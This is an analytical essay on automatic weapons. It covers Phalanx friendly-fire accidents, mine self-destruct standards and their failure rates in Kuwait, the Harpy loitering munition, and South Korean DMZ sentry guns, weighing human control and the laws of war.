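The department writes that the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. Whether the word fits depends on what the radar measured. A chaff cloud drifts roughly with the wind, far more slowly than any missile, so a sensible minimum target speed should have excluded it. A faulty part or a coding error may have made the gun ignore that limit, which would be a malfunction in the sense used earlier. But the operators may also have set the minimum low, or the radar may have misread the speed of a cloud that was spreading and tumbling. Chaff cartridges also leave the ship fast before they burst, so the gun may have begun tracking one while it was still moving at speed. In those cases the weapon worked as people had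 set it to, and repairing it would not have prevented a repeat. The published evidence does not show which of these happened.

#### Blocked sectors

Whatever the cause, a blocked firing sector would have protected the Missouri. This hold-fire condition prevents the gun from firing while its barrels point within a certain range of bearings. A gun needs permanent blocked sectors to avoid hitting its own ship's masts and deck. Sectors that protect other ships are harder to maintain because those ships move.

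The Missouri was about 270 metres long. Seen side-on from 2.5 nautical miles, it covered a little over three degrees of the horizon. With a margin of 10 degrees on each side, the blocked sector would take up about 23 degrees, or 6 per cent of the full circle. If the Missouri moved across the Jarrett's view at 15 knots, its bearing would change by almost six degrees a minute, and it would begin to leave the sector in under two minutes. A sector entered by hand would soon be wrong, so the ship's navigation radar or a data link would have to keep it up to date. The gun would also be unable to fire at a missile arriving from the direction of the friendly ship.

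#### When to switch to automatic

The crew contributed to the accident by having the gun in automatic mode with another ship within range. That was a defensible choice during a missile warning, because putting the gun on standby would have prevented the accident but also left it unable to stop a missile. USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when Iraq mistakenly attacked it in 1987. Nobody aboard had expected the attack, and two missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors.

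A Phalanx may have to fire only seconds before a missile would hit. On 30 January 2024, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile about a mile from the ship. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired it towards the Gravely. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in a little over five seconds. Nobody was hurt. It was the first time a Phalanx had shot down a Houthi missile. Public accounts do not make clear whether the gun fired automatically or an operator approved the shot.

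Mode discipline therefore means deciding who may switch the gun to automatic, on what warning, and for how long. In a group of ships, it also means telling the other ships about the switch. Launching chaff from the Missouri and putting the Jarrett's Phalanx in automatic were both sensible responses to a missile warning, but doing both at once was dangerous when the chaff fell between the ships. Parken reports that the Missouri's four Phalanxes were also in automatic during the morning attack and did not fire, so automatic mode did not make an accident inevitable.

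Bode and Watts want operators to be able to question the machine's choice of target in each attack, and they regard this as the decisive part of human control, more so than control at earlier stages such as development. Questioning the target is nearly impossible with a gun that can fire after two seconds. Either no crew has meaningful control over such a gun in automatic mode, or the crew exercises control when it decides whether to switch that mode on. The second view seems more useful for preventing accidents, because an officer who knew that the gun might fire at chaff, and knew where the Missouri was, had time to act before the burst but almost none during it. But this control would be weak if crews left the gun in automatic mode for days, because nobody can foresee everything that will fly past.

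### The Yugiri and the towed target, 1996

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder during the multinational RIMPAC exercise, more than 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for the ship to shoot at. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the jet was to fly past at 700 feet and 340 knots, and the ship's crew was to identify it first, then find and fire at the target behind it. The sky was clear, and the target was about six feet long and made of material that reflects radar well.

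The gun hit the jet instead. The jet's engines caught fire and it began to spin, but Lieutenant Commander William Royster and Lieutenant Keith Douglas ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri rescued them. Royster needed surgery for cuts to his face, while Douglas had only scrapes. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), Royster told his wife that they were alive because the rounds had struck the middle of the aircraft, not the cockpit.

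A Japanese defence official at first suggested a mechanical failure. Others said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the aircraft. Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reports that Japan's chief of naval operations later blamed the crew. The official investigation also blamed the crew, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). It found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had contacted the jet to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake. The press reports of the findings do not explain why the gun's programming did not protect the aircraft.

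The gunnery officer made a timing error, but how much better timing could have helped depends on the length of the cable towing the target. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said it was only 100 metres behind. At 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second, the target would have been 23 seconds behind the jet on the longer cable and little more than half a second behind on the shorter one.

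With the long cable, the gun's rule that a threat must be approaching could have kept the jet safe. If the jet flies over the ship, it is about two kilometres past when the target is still two kilometres away. The jet is then moving away, so it fails that test, while the target still passes. The crew only has to keep the gun from firing until the jet has gone by. With a 100-metre cable, both would be approaching until the last moment, and no order to fire could have been safe. The investigators' emphasis on the jet's position makes much more sense if the cable was long.

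This accident is therefore hard to call a pure rule failure. A towing aircraft fits E during its approach, and the planners must have known that, since they relied on the crew to wait. The gunnery officer's order removed the last safeguard, and the gun then aimed at whatever satisfied its rule. Something similar happened in Iraq in 2003, when a Patriot officer ordered launchers to ready while a false target was already on the screen. An order to fire a gun like Phalanx allows it to shoot at anything that fits its rule, even though the order sounds as if it refers to a particular object.

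Officials stopped live firing by ships in the exercise until the investigation was over, and Japan said it would discipline both officers. A stricter procedure would keep the firing circuit disconnected until the pilot reports that he is clear and a second person on the ship confirms it on radar. It could also block the gun from firing in the direction of the jet's approach. Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and video cameras, which TWZ says help crews identify a target by sight. The navy added them mainly so that the gun could engage small boats and slow aircraft. Crews have time to check the picture during an exercise, but often won't during a missile attack.

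### Lohatlha, 2007

A gun can also fire without any targeting rule being involved. In May 1994 sailors on the cruiser USS Lake Erie, in port at Pearl Harbor, were testing the firing circuit of a Phalanx when it shot two rounds over the harbour. The navy's investigators found that the crew had not properly done the required inspections, so nobody had noticed the rounds in the ammunition feed. The navy believes the two rounds landed on an empty hillside.

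The best-known accident with an automatic gun, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatlha, may belong in the same category. On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung away from its intended direction and fired into neighbouring gun positions, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than ten others. Unlike Phalanx, the Oerlikon does not search for targets itself. A separate fire-control radar can aim it remotely, or a gunner can aim it from a seat on the mount.

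An army spokesman said soon afterwards that the gun, which he described as computer-operated, seemed to have jammed before it opened fire uncontrollably. Newspapers and technology sites took up the idea of a software fault, and the accident became a stock example in debates about killer robots. The official inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small pin that had broken in the mechanism for switching the gun between hand and motor drive.

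If software had classified the soldiers as a target, Lohatlha would be a case of a weapon selecting the wrong people. The official finding does not suggest that any engagement rule selected them, only that the barrels moved because a part broke and the soldiers were in the way. A broken pin in the drive would explain why the gun turned, but does not by itself explain why it was firing as it turned. A gunner may have had the trigger pressed, a jammed round may have gone off, or the firing circuit may have had its own fault. The case is weak support for any claim about brittle rules, because mechanical failure is the best-supported explanation and the public evidence does not establish the whole sequence of events.

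It is much better evidence for physical cut-offs. A steel stop can keep the mount from turning beyond a safe arc, or a switch on the turning ring can break the firing circuit when the barrels leave that arc. Either works whether the fault is a bad rule, a coding error or a broken pin, as long as it does not depend on the part that failed.

An emergency button is a poor substitute for a switch that automatically cuts the firing circuit when the gun turns too far. Each barrel of the Oerlikon fires about 550 rounds a minute, so the pair fires about 18 a second. A soldier who takes two seconds to understand what is happening and hit a button will stop the gun after about 37 rounds. If the mount turned at 60 degrees per second and a switch cut the circuit 20 degrees from the planned line of fire, the switch would act after a third of a second, before the barrels reached the next gun.

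Targets on a firing range all appear on one side, so a stop that limits an anti-aircraft gun to a narrow arc takes away almost no useful coverage there, though in war it would leave most of the sky undefended. Range planners can also keep crews off the line between one gun and the next, so that a barrel that turns too far points at empty ground.

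## Mines and the Harpy: weapons that wait for a signature

Unlike a Phalanx, which applies its engagement rule only while its crew leaves it in automatic mode, a mine applies its rule without supervision until its parts fail, which can take decades.

Most mines have very short rules. An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a trip wire. Anti-tank mines often need the pressure of a wheel or track. But GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report on the 1991 Gulf War by the auditors of the US Congress, notes that some respond to sound, vibration or a magnetic field without contact. At sea, a contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, and an influence mine explodes when its sensors detect a passing ship's magnetism, noise or pressure wave.

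Some anti-tank mines also have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tries to move it. Armies add it to stop enemy soldiers from clearing minefields, but it also sets off the mine if a farmer tries to move it. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records Austria's understanding that such a device does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine. The legal category depends on what the mine is primarily designed to hit, even though the added trigger responds to people.

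### The same rule after the war

A mine's firing conditions stay the same while the people around it change. Suppose an army lays 1,000 anti-personnel mines across farmland and enemy soldiers set off 50 of them. The other 950 are still there when the fighting ends and the farmers return. From then on, nearly every new victim will be a civilian, although no mine has malfunctioned.

Something like this may be happening in Syria, where large numbers of displaced people have gone home. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured 1,602 people there in 2025, 50 per cent more than the year before, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. The figures come from Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which counted at least 6,929 casualties worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020. Of those whose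 status it could establish, 84 per cent were civilians. The counts include casualties from unexploded shells and bomblets as well as mines.

Scharre and Horowitz note that debates about autonomous weapons usually leave out mines because they are simple, predictable and immobile. The person who lays a mine may not know who will set it off, but does know where it is. They acknowledge that this kind of control depends on accurate records and on someone holding the ground. A mine's surroundings can also change even if the mine doesn't move. According to GAO, US Marines in the Gulf War found that blowing sand covered mines laid on the surface and exposed buried ones.

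### From the one-hour limit to self-destruction

In the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, governments agreed on limits on the use of automatic contact mines at sea. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless if it broke loose, and a torpedo if it missed.

These conditions disarm a weapon once its surroundings are likely to differ from those its user expected. A mine drifting at one knot covers one nautical mile in the permitted hour. In a week it would cover 168 and could drift into a neutral shipping lane.

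The convention's other duties were looser. Governments had to warn shipping about unwatched minefields as soon as military needs allowed, and to do their utmost to remove their mines after the war. They could not mine an enemy's coast solely to intercept merchant ships, but could get around this by naming a second purpose. The convention also applied only if every country in the war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war and effectively excludes modern influence mines. The convention has still influenced customary law, the rules that bind states because of their general practice.

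*Amended Protocol II* (1996), an agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical standards for land mines. Designers must build anti-personnel mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as its battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

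If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain live after 30 days, but no more than 10 after 120 days. When the full 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable at least 990 of them, or 99 per cent:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 10.

The 990 disabled mines no longer explode when someone steps on them, but they still contain explosive. Because deminers can't tell by looking which ten still work, they have to treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

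The standard covers all anti-personnel mines that an army delivers from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery. It also covers mines laid by hand, unless the army marks, fences and guards the area and clears it before leaving. Under the protocol, an army forced out by an enemy attack is exempt from these duties until it regains control of the area. Civilians may then face long-lived mines behind an unguarded fence, although the force that takes the ground must protect them as far as it can.

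Other mines have weaker limits. The protocol requires self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanisms on anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance only "to the extent feasible". It does not require them on anti-vehicle mines laid by hand, and it does not cover anti-ship mines. The percentages are design standards for activated mines, so deminers may find different rates in a particular field.

### What deminers found in Kuwait

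According to Small Arms Review, American forces used 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, of which 27,967 were anti-personnel mines and the rest anti-vehicle. Most came from Gator cluster bombs, which scatter both kinds.

According to an army field manual quoted by GAO, a scatterable mine needs two signals to arm, usually a physical one such as spin or acceleration and an electronic one. After a delay that lets it come to rest, it tests its circuits, and about 0.5 per cent of mines fail the test and destroy themselves at once. The rest stay active until something sets them off or they self-destruct on a timer, usually after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The timing varies somewhat, so a four-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

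The Pentagon told GAO that self-destruction worked 99.99 per cent of the time, which implies about 12 failures among 118,000 mines. But Conventional Munitions Systems, a company Kuwait hired to clear one of seven battlefield sectors, reported finding 1,977 unexploded American mines. The army's field manual gives a failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent, which fits that count much better.

| Source of the failure rate | Share that fail to self-destruct | Expected failures among 118,000 mines |
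|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.01% | 12 |
| Field manual, lower figure | 2% | 2,360 |
| Field manual, higher figure | 5% | 5,900 |

The company's data have a serious inconsistency. CMS reported 746 anti-tank mines of one artillery-fired type, but the Pentagon said its forces had fired only 432. Either CMS misidentified some of the mines or American forces used more than they recorded. Excluding all mines of that type would still leave a count of 1,231, about 100 times the expected 12.

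The Department of Defense told GAO that the draft report contained factual errors, and it objected to the CMS data in particular. GAO replied that the department had offered no alternative figures and had used the same data in its own study of cleanup costs. The department's programme manager for mines had also visited the operation and judged its methods and records thorough.

The count makes the Pentagon's failure rate hard to believe for Kuwait, but it does not establish the true rate, because nobody knows how many mines fell in that sector or how many of the 1,977 could still explode. CMS staff treated them all as hazardous. Some believed they had experienced Gator mines going off by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat.

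The Pentagon's figure had solid evidence behind it, but from a different setting. In 14 years of proving-ground tests on almost 67,000 mines, none remained live. If the trials were independent, that result gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate under those conditions was below one in 22,000. Army manuals warn, however, that scatterable mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and vegetation, and that 5 to 15 per cent come to rest on their edges.

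Even a 5 per cent failure rate would be far better than no timer, since 95 per cent of the mines would destroy themselves. Until they do, troops need to know where the mines are, and in the Gulf War they often did not. One army report found that the air force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. Ground units later discovered they were driving through the minefields.

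The evidence that American mines harmed American troops is less clear. Mines killed or injured 81 Americans in the war, and the services attributed these casualties to Iraqi mines or mines of unknown type. American mines may have caused some of the other casualties that investigators could not trace. An army report blamed deaths on the failure to mark dangerous areas, but those areas included fields of unexploded bomblets as well as Gator minefields.

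### Anti-personnel mines return to Europe

The 1997 Ottawa treaty, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The first countries to leave did so because of the threat from Russia. According to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026, and Poland on 20 February. About 162 countries remain.

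Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a deputy head of the Polish parliament's defence committee, argued that Ukraine had significantly delayed the Russian invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. She said that any war in Poland would involve such mines, so the only question was whether some of them would be Polish. Delay is a plausible benefit that casualty records would not show, but the figure comes from a politician defending the policy. When GAO asked about the mines American forces used in 1991, the Pentagon could provide no evidence that they had caused enemy losses or restricted enemy movement.

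Ukraine remains a party to the Ottawa Treaty but says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reject this because the treaty does not allow suspension. According to Boursorama, Landmine Monitor found that Russia had used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine and that Ukraine had produced and used new ones, including 3D-printed mines dropped by drones. Ukraine and the United States are parties to *Amended Protocol II*, whose self-destruct standards cover anti-personnel mines dropped from aircraft.

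The United States has never joined the Ottawa treaty, and its restrictions on anti-personnel mines depend largely on presidential policy, which a later president can change. A 1996 directive limited the use of mines without self-destruct timers to Korea. A 1998 directive aimed to end the use of all anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003, but later presidents have both loosened and tightened the policy. Landmine Monitor's 2026 report lists the United States as a possible recent user.

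### The Harpy

In an encapsulated torpedo mine, the signal from a passing ship opens a capsule and releases a torpedo, which then homes in on a nearby target. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz reported that Russia and China had one such mine, the PMK-2, in service. They consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine. A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it.

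The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that attacks radars. Operators launch it towards an area where they expect to find enemy radars, without needing to know their exact locations. It flies a search pattern while its seeker checks radar emissions against preset criteria. When an emission matches, the Harpy dives into the source and explodes. The operators choose the kind of target and the area, but not the particular radar.

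In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found that the Harpy was the only loitering munition in operation, and that Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The United States had withdrawn a similar anti-ship missile in the 1990s. Since 2015 the term "loitering munition" has also come to include many small armed drones whose operators choose a target on a video screen. Used that way, these drones are semi-autonomous.

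A homing missile may use much the same seeker as a Harpy but has far less time to find something unexpected. The American high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) has a range of about 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long. A HARM will therefore probably hit nothing unless the pilot launches it at a known or likely radar.

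### One targeting error in four weapons

Scharre compares these two weapons with two hypothetical drones that could return to base and fly again. Both drones search a wide area and carry several missiles, but one needs a person to approve each attack and the other does not. He supposes that all four weapons have the same fault, which makes them misidentify friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars.

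A HARM can attack the wrong object only if that object is in its seeker's field of view during its short flight. A Harpy searches for hours and could encounter a wrong object at any point, but it can attack only once. The fully autonomous drone can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles, and Scharre suggests it might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours. The semi-autonomous drone can search just as widely, but a person can reject each mistaken target or stop the mission after the first wrong attack.

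An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the differences can be. Suppose the faulty seeker mistakes a common type of civilian radar for a military one, and that these civilian radars are scattered at random, with an average of one per 10,000 square kilometres. The enemy has switched off its own radars, so the weapons find only civilian ones. The semi-autonomous drone's controller rejects nine out of ten mistaken targets and ends the mission after one wrong attack. The fully autonomous drone carries four missiles.

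| Weapon | Area searched (km²) | Average number of civilian radars found | Most wrong attacks possible | Average number of wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 20 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Harpy | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Semi-autonomous drone | 40,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Fully autonomous drone | 40,000 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |

Human approval cuts the drone's wrong attacks by about 90 per cent. Scharre concludes that the semi-autonomous drone's damage potential is limited, like a HARM's. That holds for the harm from each missile, but a long patrol gives the controller many chances to approve a wrong target. If the controller rejected only half the mistaken targets, the chance of a wrong attack would rise from 33 to 86 per cent. A controller who sees only the seeker's classification could easily miss that many.

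The single-use Harpy is also more dangerous when many are launched. Ten Harpies with the same fault, each searching a separate area of the same size, would make about four wrong attacks on average. The operators could stop launching them after learning of the first mistake, but Scharre says they might not be able to recall those already in the air.

The comparison is a thought experiment, and Scharre describes no case of a Harpy attacking the wrong radar. But the F-16 pilot who mistakenly attacked a Patriot radar in Iraq in 2003 used a HARM, the most constrained weapon in the comparison. The missile's narrow field of view protected other radars but could not correct the pilot's mistake.

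### What a radar signal leaves out

A rule based on radar emissions is much narrower than one based on weight. An ambulance or tractor does not emit air defence radar pulses, so a working Harpy will not attack most civilian objects that would set off a mine. But the signal identifies only a kind of equipment, and whether an attack is lawful and sensible depends on more than that.

A radar's signal does not reliably show who owns the radar. A seeker can measure features such as frequency and the interval between pulses, but two armies that bought the same model may send out nearly identical signals. Designers can program the weapon to hold fire on friendly types of radar, but if the enemy also uses one of those types, the designers have to choose between putting friendly radars at risk and sparing the enemy's.

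The radar signal also doesn't show who is nearby. Scharre points out that a person launching a HARM can consider whether the target radar is in a town, while a person launching a Harpy can judge only the area as a whole. Suppose nine of ten likely radar sites are in open desert and the tenth is beside a hospital. A commander choosing individual targets can leave the tenth alone. If a Harpy is equally likely to find the radar at any of the ten sites, a commander who launches it accepts a one-in-ten chance of attacking the one beside the hospital.

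A signal also cannot show whether the commander still wants the attack, because a radar looks the same to the seeker before and after a ceasefire. The fully autonomous drone would make this problem worse because armed forces could send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. Scharre warns that it might then attack a genuine enemy radar when its operators did not intend to start a war. A Harpy cannot make such patrols because it does not come back, so launching one is already a decision to use force.

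### Time limits, boundaries, self-destruction and recall

A time limit reduces the chance that circumstances will change while a weapon is searching. If an army launches four Harpies an hour and each flies for 2.7 hours without finding a target, about 11 will be in the air when a ceasefire begins. Limiting each flight to one hour would reduce this to four. The limit would also give each Harpy less time to find an enemy radar, and it would not protect a friendly radar that the Harpy found first.

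Designers can also set a boundary that the weapon must not cross. A boundary protects radars in a neighbouring country or a known town more reliably than the seeker can, because it depends on the weapon's position, not on the radar signal. It does not protect civilian or friendly radars inside the permitted area. It also depends on accurate navigation, so false satellite signals could lead the weapon outside the boundary while its computer still calculates that it is inside.

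Self-destruction is meant for weapons that reach the end of their permitted time without finding a target. Without it, a Harpy that ran out of fuel over a village would fall with a live warhead. The self-destruct timer does not restrict attacks before it runs out, and its reliability on a test range may be a poor predictor of its reliability in the field, as it was for the mines in Kuwait.

Recall lets operators respond to changes whose timing nobody could predict, which a timer cannot do. After the Gulf War, American officers recommended scatterable mines that troops could switch off to open a lane and then switch on again. A radio link could let operators call back a loitering munition after a ceasefire. But someone has to realise that the attack is no longer wanted and get the order through in time.

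The enemy may also jam the link, and armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for places where they expect to lose communications. Designers therefore have to decide what the weapon does when the link is lost. If it continues unless ordered to stop, jamming could leave it attacking after a ceasefire. If it stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue, jamming prevents it from attacking any radar in the area, including the enemy's.

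## Sentry guns on the Korean border: people as targets

A sentry gun is a machine gun on a motorised mount, with cameras that search for people and software that aims the gun at them. It guards ground much as a minefield does, but it can watch an intruder for several minutes before shooting and speak to him through a loudspeaker. The two best-known models, Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1 and DoDAAM's Super aEgis II, are South Korean. Their makers intended them for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide that has separated North and South Korea since the armistice of 1953.

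Both guns find people chiefly by heat and movement and cannot tell soldiers from civilians, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* also gives its firing range as 3 kilometres, but that is probably the range of the cameras. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, puts the range of accurate fire at 2 kilometres. The SGR-A1 carries a lighter gun with a range of 800 metres.

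Samsung's spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, justified the machine by saying that human guards "can easily fall asleep" or lose concentration (Stars and Stripes, quoted in We Are The Mighty). This is a reason to automate surveillance, but it does not by itself justify automating the firing.

### Does a person have to approve fire?

DoDAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to detect, question and shoot intruders by itself. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous modes. In the semi-autonomous mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then order the shot by hand. Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) attributes the password to fears that the gun would fire without warning.

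DoDAAM said that all its customers used the semi-autonomous mode, but the company is the only source for this claim. The product still had its other modes, so a customer could switch to one of them by changing a setting.

Whether the SGR-A1 can fire on its own is more disputed. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), an essay defending such guns, says that reliable reports describe a mode in which the gun selects and shoots people and an operator can only switch it off. It cites the head of Samsung's development team, who said in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from "should" that the robot could make the decision, but an engineer might say the same about a gun that cannot fire on its own.

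Samsung denied that the gun could fire automatically. The company said in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and Huh repeated in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. SIPRI also describes a gun that alerts an operator and hands over control, with at least two people, an operator and a commander, for each robot. Velez-Green suggests that bad press gave Samsung a motive to deny an automatic mode, which is plausible but is not evidence that the mode existed. The evidence better supports the view that people approved fire in normal use, but it remains unresolved whether the software could have fired without their approval.

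### Were the guns ever in the zone?

SIPRI says neither gun was ever fielded in the DMZ, because the armistice prohibits weapons there, but Velez-Green reports a test in the zone in 2010 and several working units afterwards. Army Technology, citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, places the 2010 trial at a guard post on the southern side of the zone. StrategyPage (2011) says South Korea was installing the Super aEgis II "along" the zone.

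These accounts conflict less if the guns stood at the southern edge of the zone. The boundary between the two Koreas runs down the middle, about 2 kilometres from that edge. A Super aEgis II on the edge could hit a person anywhere up to the boundary, while an SGR-A1 could cover less than half the distance. A gun can therefore apply a rule to people inside the zone without being in it.

According to SIPRI, the SGR-A1 was also deployed experimentally in Afghanistan and Iraq, and was out of service by 2017. DoDAAM had reportedly sold the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to protect air bases and infrastructure. Newer writing adds little about the machines. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026), a legal defence of autonomous weapons, still relies on two 2015 articles for the claim that South Korean guns can recognise surrender. It is unclear whether either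 model guards any part of the Korean border in 2026.

### The rule that everyone in the zone is an enemy

Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any person in the DMZ as an enemy, according to Velez-Green. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* adds that the gun then prompts the person for an access code and checks it by voice recognition. In the earlier notation, E is any human shape inside the zone, and a correct code or a recognised surrender is a hold-fire condition.

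Velez-Green defends the rule by arguing that the zone contains no civilians and that most refugees leave North Korea through China. He accepts that the same rule would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border. The DMZ does contain civilians, however, in the South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that South Korea halted an early plan to replace guards with robots because the sensors had failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. If that is right, refugees did enter the zone, and the sensors could not reliably detect them, let alone distinguish them from soldiers.

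As with Patriot's false alarms, the rule's accuracy depends on how many real enemies there are. Border guns operate almost entirely in quiet years. Suppose that in one such year two infiltrators, ten defectors and eight lost civilians enter the zone. The rule is wrong about 18 of the 20. If 2,000 North Korean soldiers then attack, it is wrong about 18 of 2,020 people, or fewer than one in a hundred.

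The laws of war presume the opposite. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. An army can answer that there is little reason for such doubt in a fenced and mined strip, and some lawyers accept this. According to SIPRI, they would allow fully automatic fire where it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and the circumstances make the force proportionate.

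### Four people in front of the gun

Suppose a gun in fully automatic mode applies Samsung's rule, except to people who give a valid access code or raise their hands. Four people enter the zone at night.

| Person | What the sensors can observe | What the laws of war require | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a rifle | A warm, moving human shape, perhaps a weapon | They permit an attack while he is fighting | Fires |
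| Defecting soldier, running south | The same, moving faster | No attack once he clearly expresses an intention to surrender | Fires unless he stops and raises his hands |
| Lost civilian | A human shape, perhaps carrying something | No attack unless the civilian takes a direct part in the fighting | Fires unless the civilian happens to raise both hands |
| Wounded soldier | A human shape on the ground, still or crawling | No attack if his wounds have left him unable to defend himself and he commits no hostile act | Fires if he moves |

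The rule gives the right result for the attacker, but only because it makes the gun shoot nearly everyone. The gun would also shoot him if he had turned round and were heading home. In wartime the law permits that too, since an enemy soldier who retreats without surrendering remains a lawful target.

A sentry gun could lawfully kill a defector even though its owners would want him alive. Until he makes his intention clear, he is an enemy soldier coming towards the border. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the line at Panmunjom while his own side shot at him, and South Korean soldiers crawled out to drag him to safety. He could hardly have stopped to raise his hands. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the laws of war better than people do, because he values the human capacity to go beyond what the rules demand. A programmer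 could add an exception for a person under fire from the north, but only after somebody had thought of that case.

The access code does not protect the lost civilian, since only South Korean personnel would know it. Silence is as ambiguous as a missing IFF reply, but under the gun's rules it is grounds for firing.

A wounded soldier who can no longer defend himself is hors de combat (out of the fight) and protected from attack. The same protection covers prisoners and people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019), a paper for the organisation Article 36, adds that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not protected, and that forces may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors.

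Wood points out that a wound alone does not protect a soldier who keeps fighting. The law protects those whom an attacker should recognise as hors de combat (out of the fight), and what he should recognise depends on the information reasonably available to him. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at an enemy before shooting, whereas the pilot of a fast jet cannot. A sentry gun is closer to the infantryman, because it stays in one place with cameras and a microphone. An army might fit poorer sensors to reduce what it is expected to recognise, but Wood says that technical limits restrict where commanders may use the weapon and do not excuse anyone from the law.

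He also accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy it engages would amount to a denial of quarter. Such a weapon must either recognise people who are out of the fight or work in a way that spares them, for instance by striking only once. A sentry gun could similarly fire one short burst at a person, then hold fire until an operator has looked at that person.

#### The stricter standard for police

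All this assumes an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, and perhaps in a quiet year under an armistice, a state guarding its border must meet law enforcement standards. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) therefore examines a border sentry gun under both humanitarian and human rights law. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, allow officers to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers must normally also give a clear warning and enough time to obey it.

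Under that standard, crossing a fence does not justify killing anyone. The gun could not lawfully shoot the defector, the lost civilian or the wounded man, and it could shoot the infiltrator only if he threatened someone's life and less force would not stop him. A human guard may fire to save his own life, but the gun has no life to protect, so only danger to people can justify its firing.

### Recognising surrender

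The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that surrender is hard for robots to recognise, beginning with the problem of perceiving it at all. He thinks it can still be ethical to use a weapon that lacks this ability if the target has only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. He expects weapons that operate with great autonomy, or for long periods between release and impact, to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

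How the argument applies to a sentry gun depends on when a person makes the last decision. If an operator looks at the intruder and orders the shot, the bullet takes about two seconds to travel 800 metres, a delay that a human marksman could not avoid either. If an officer switched the gun to automatic three weeks earlier, anyone who has entered the area since then could have surrendered without a person noticing.

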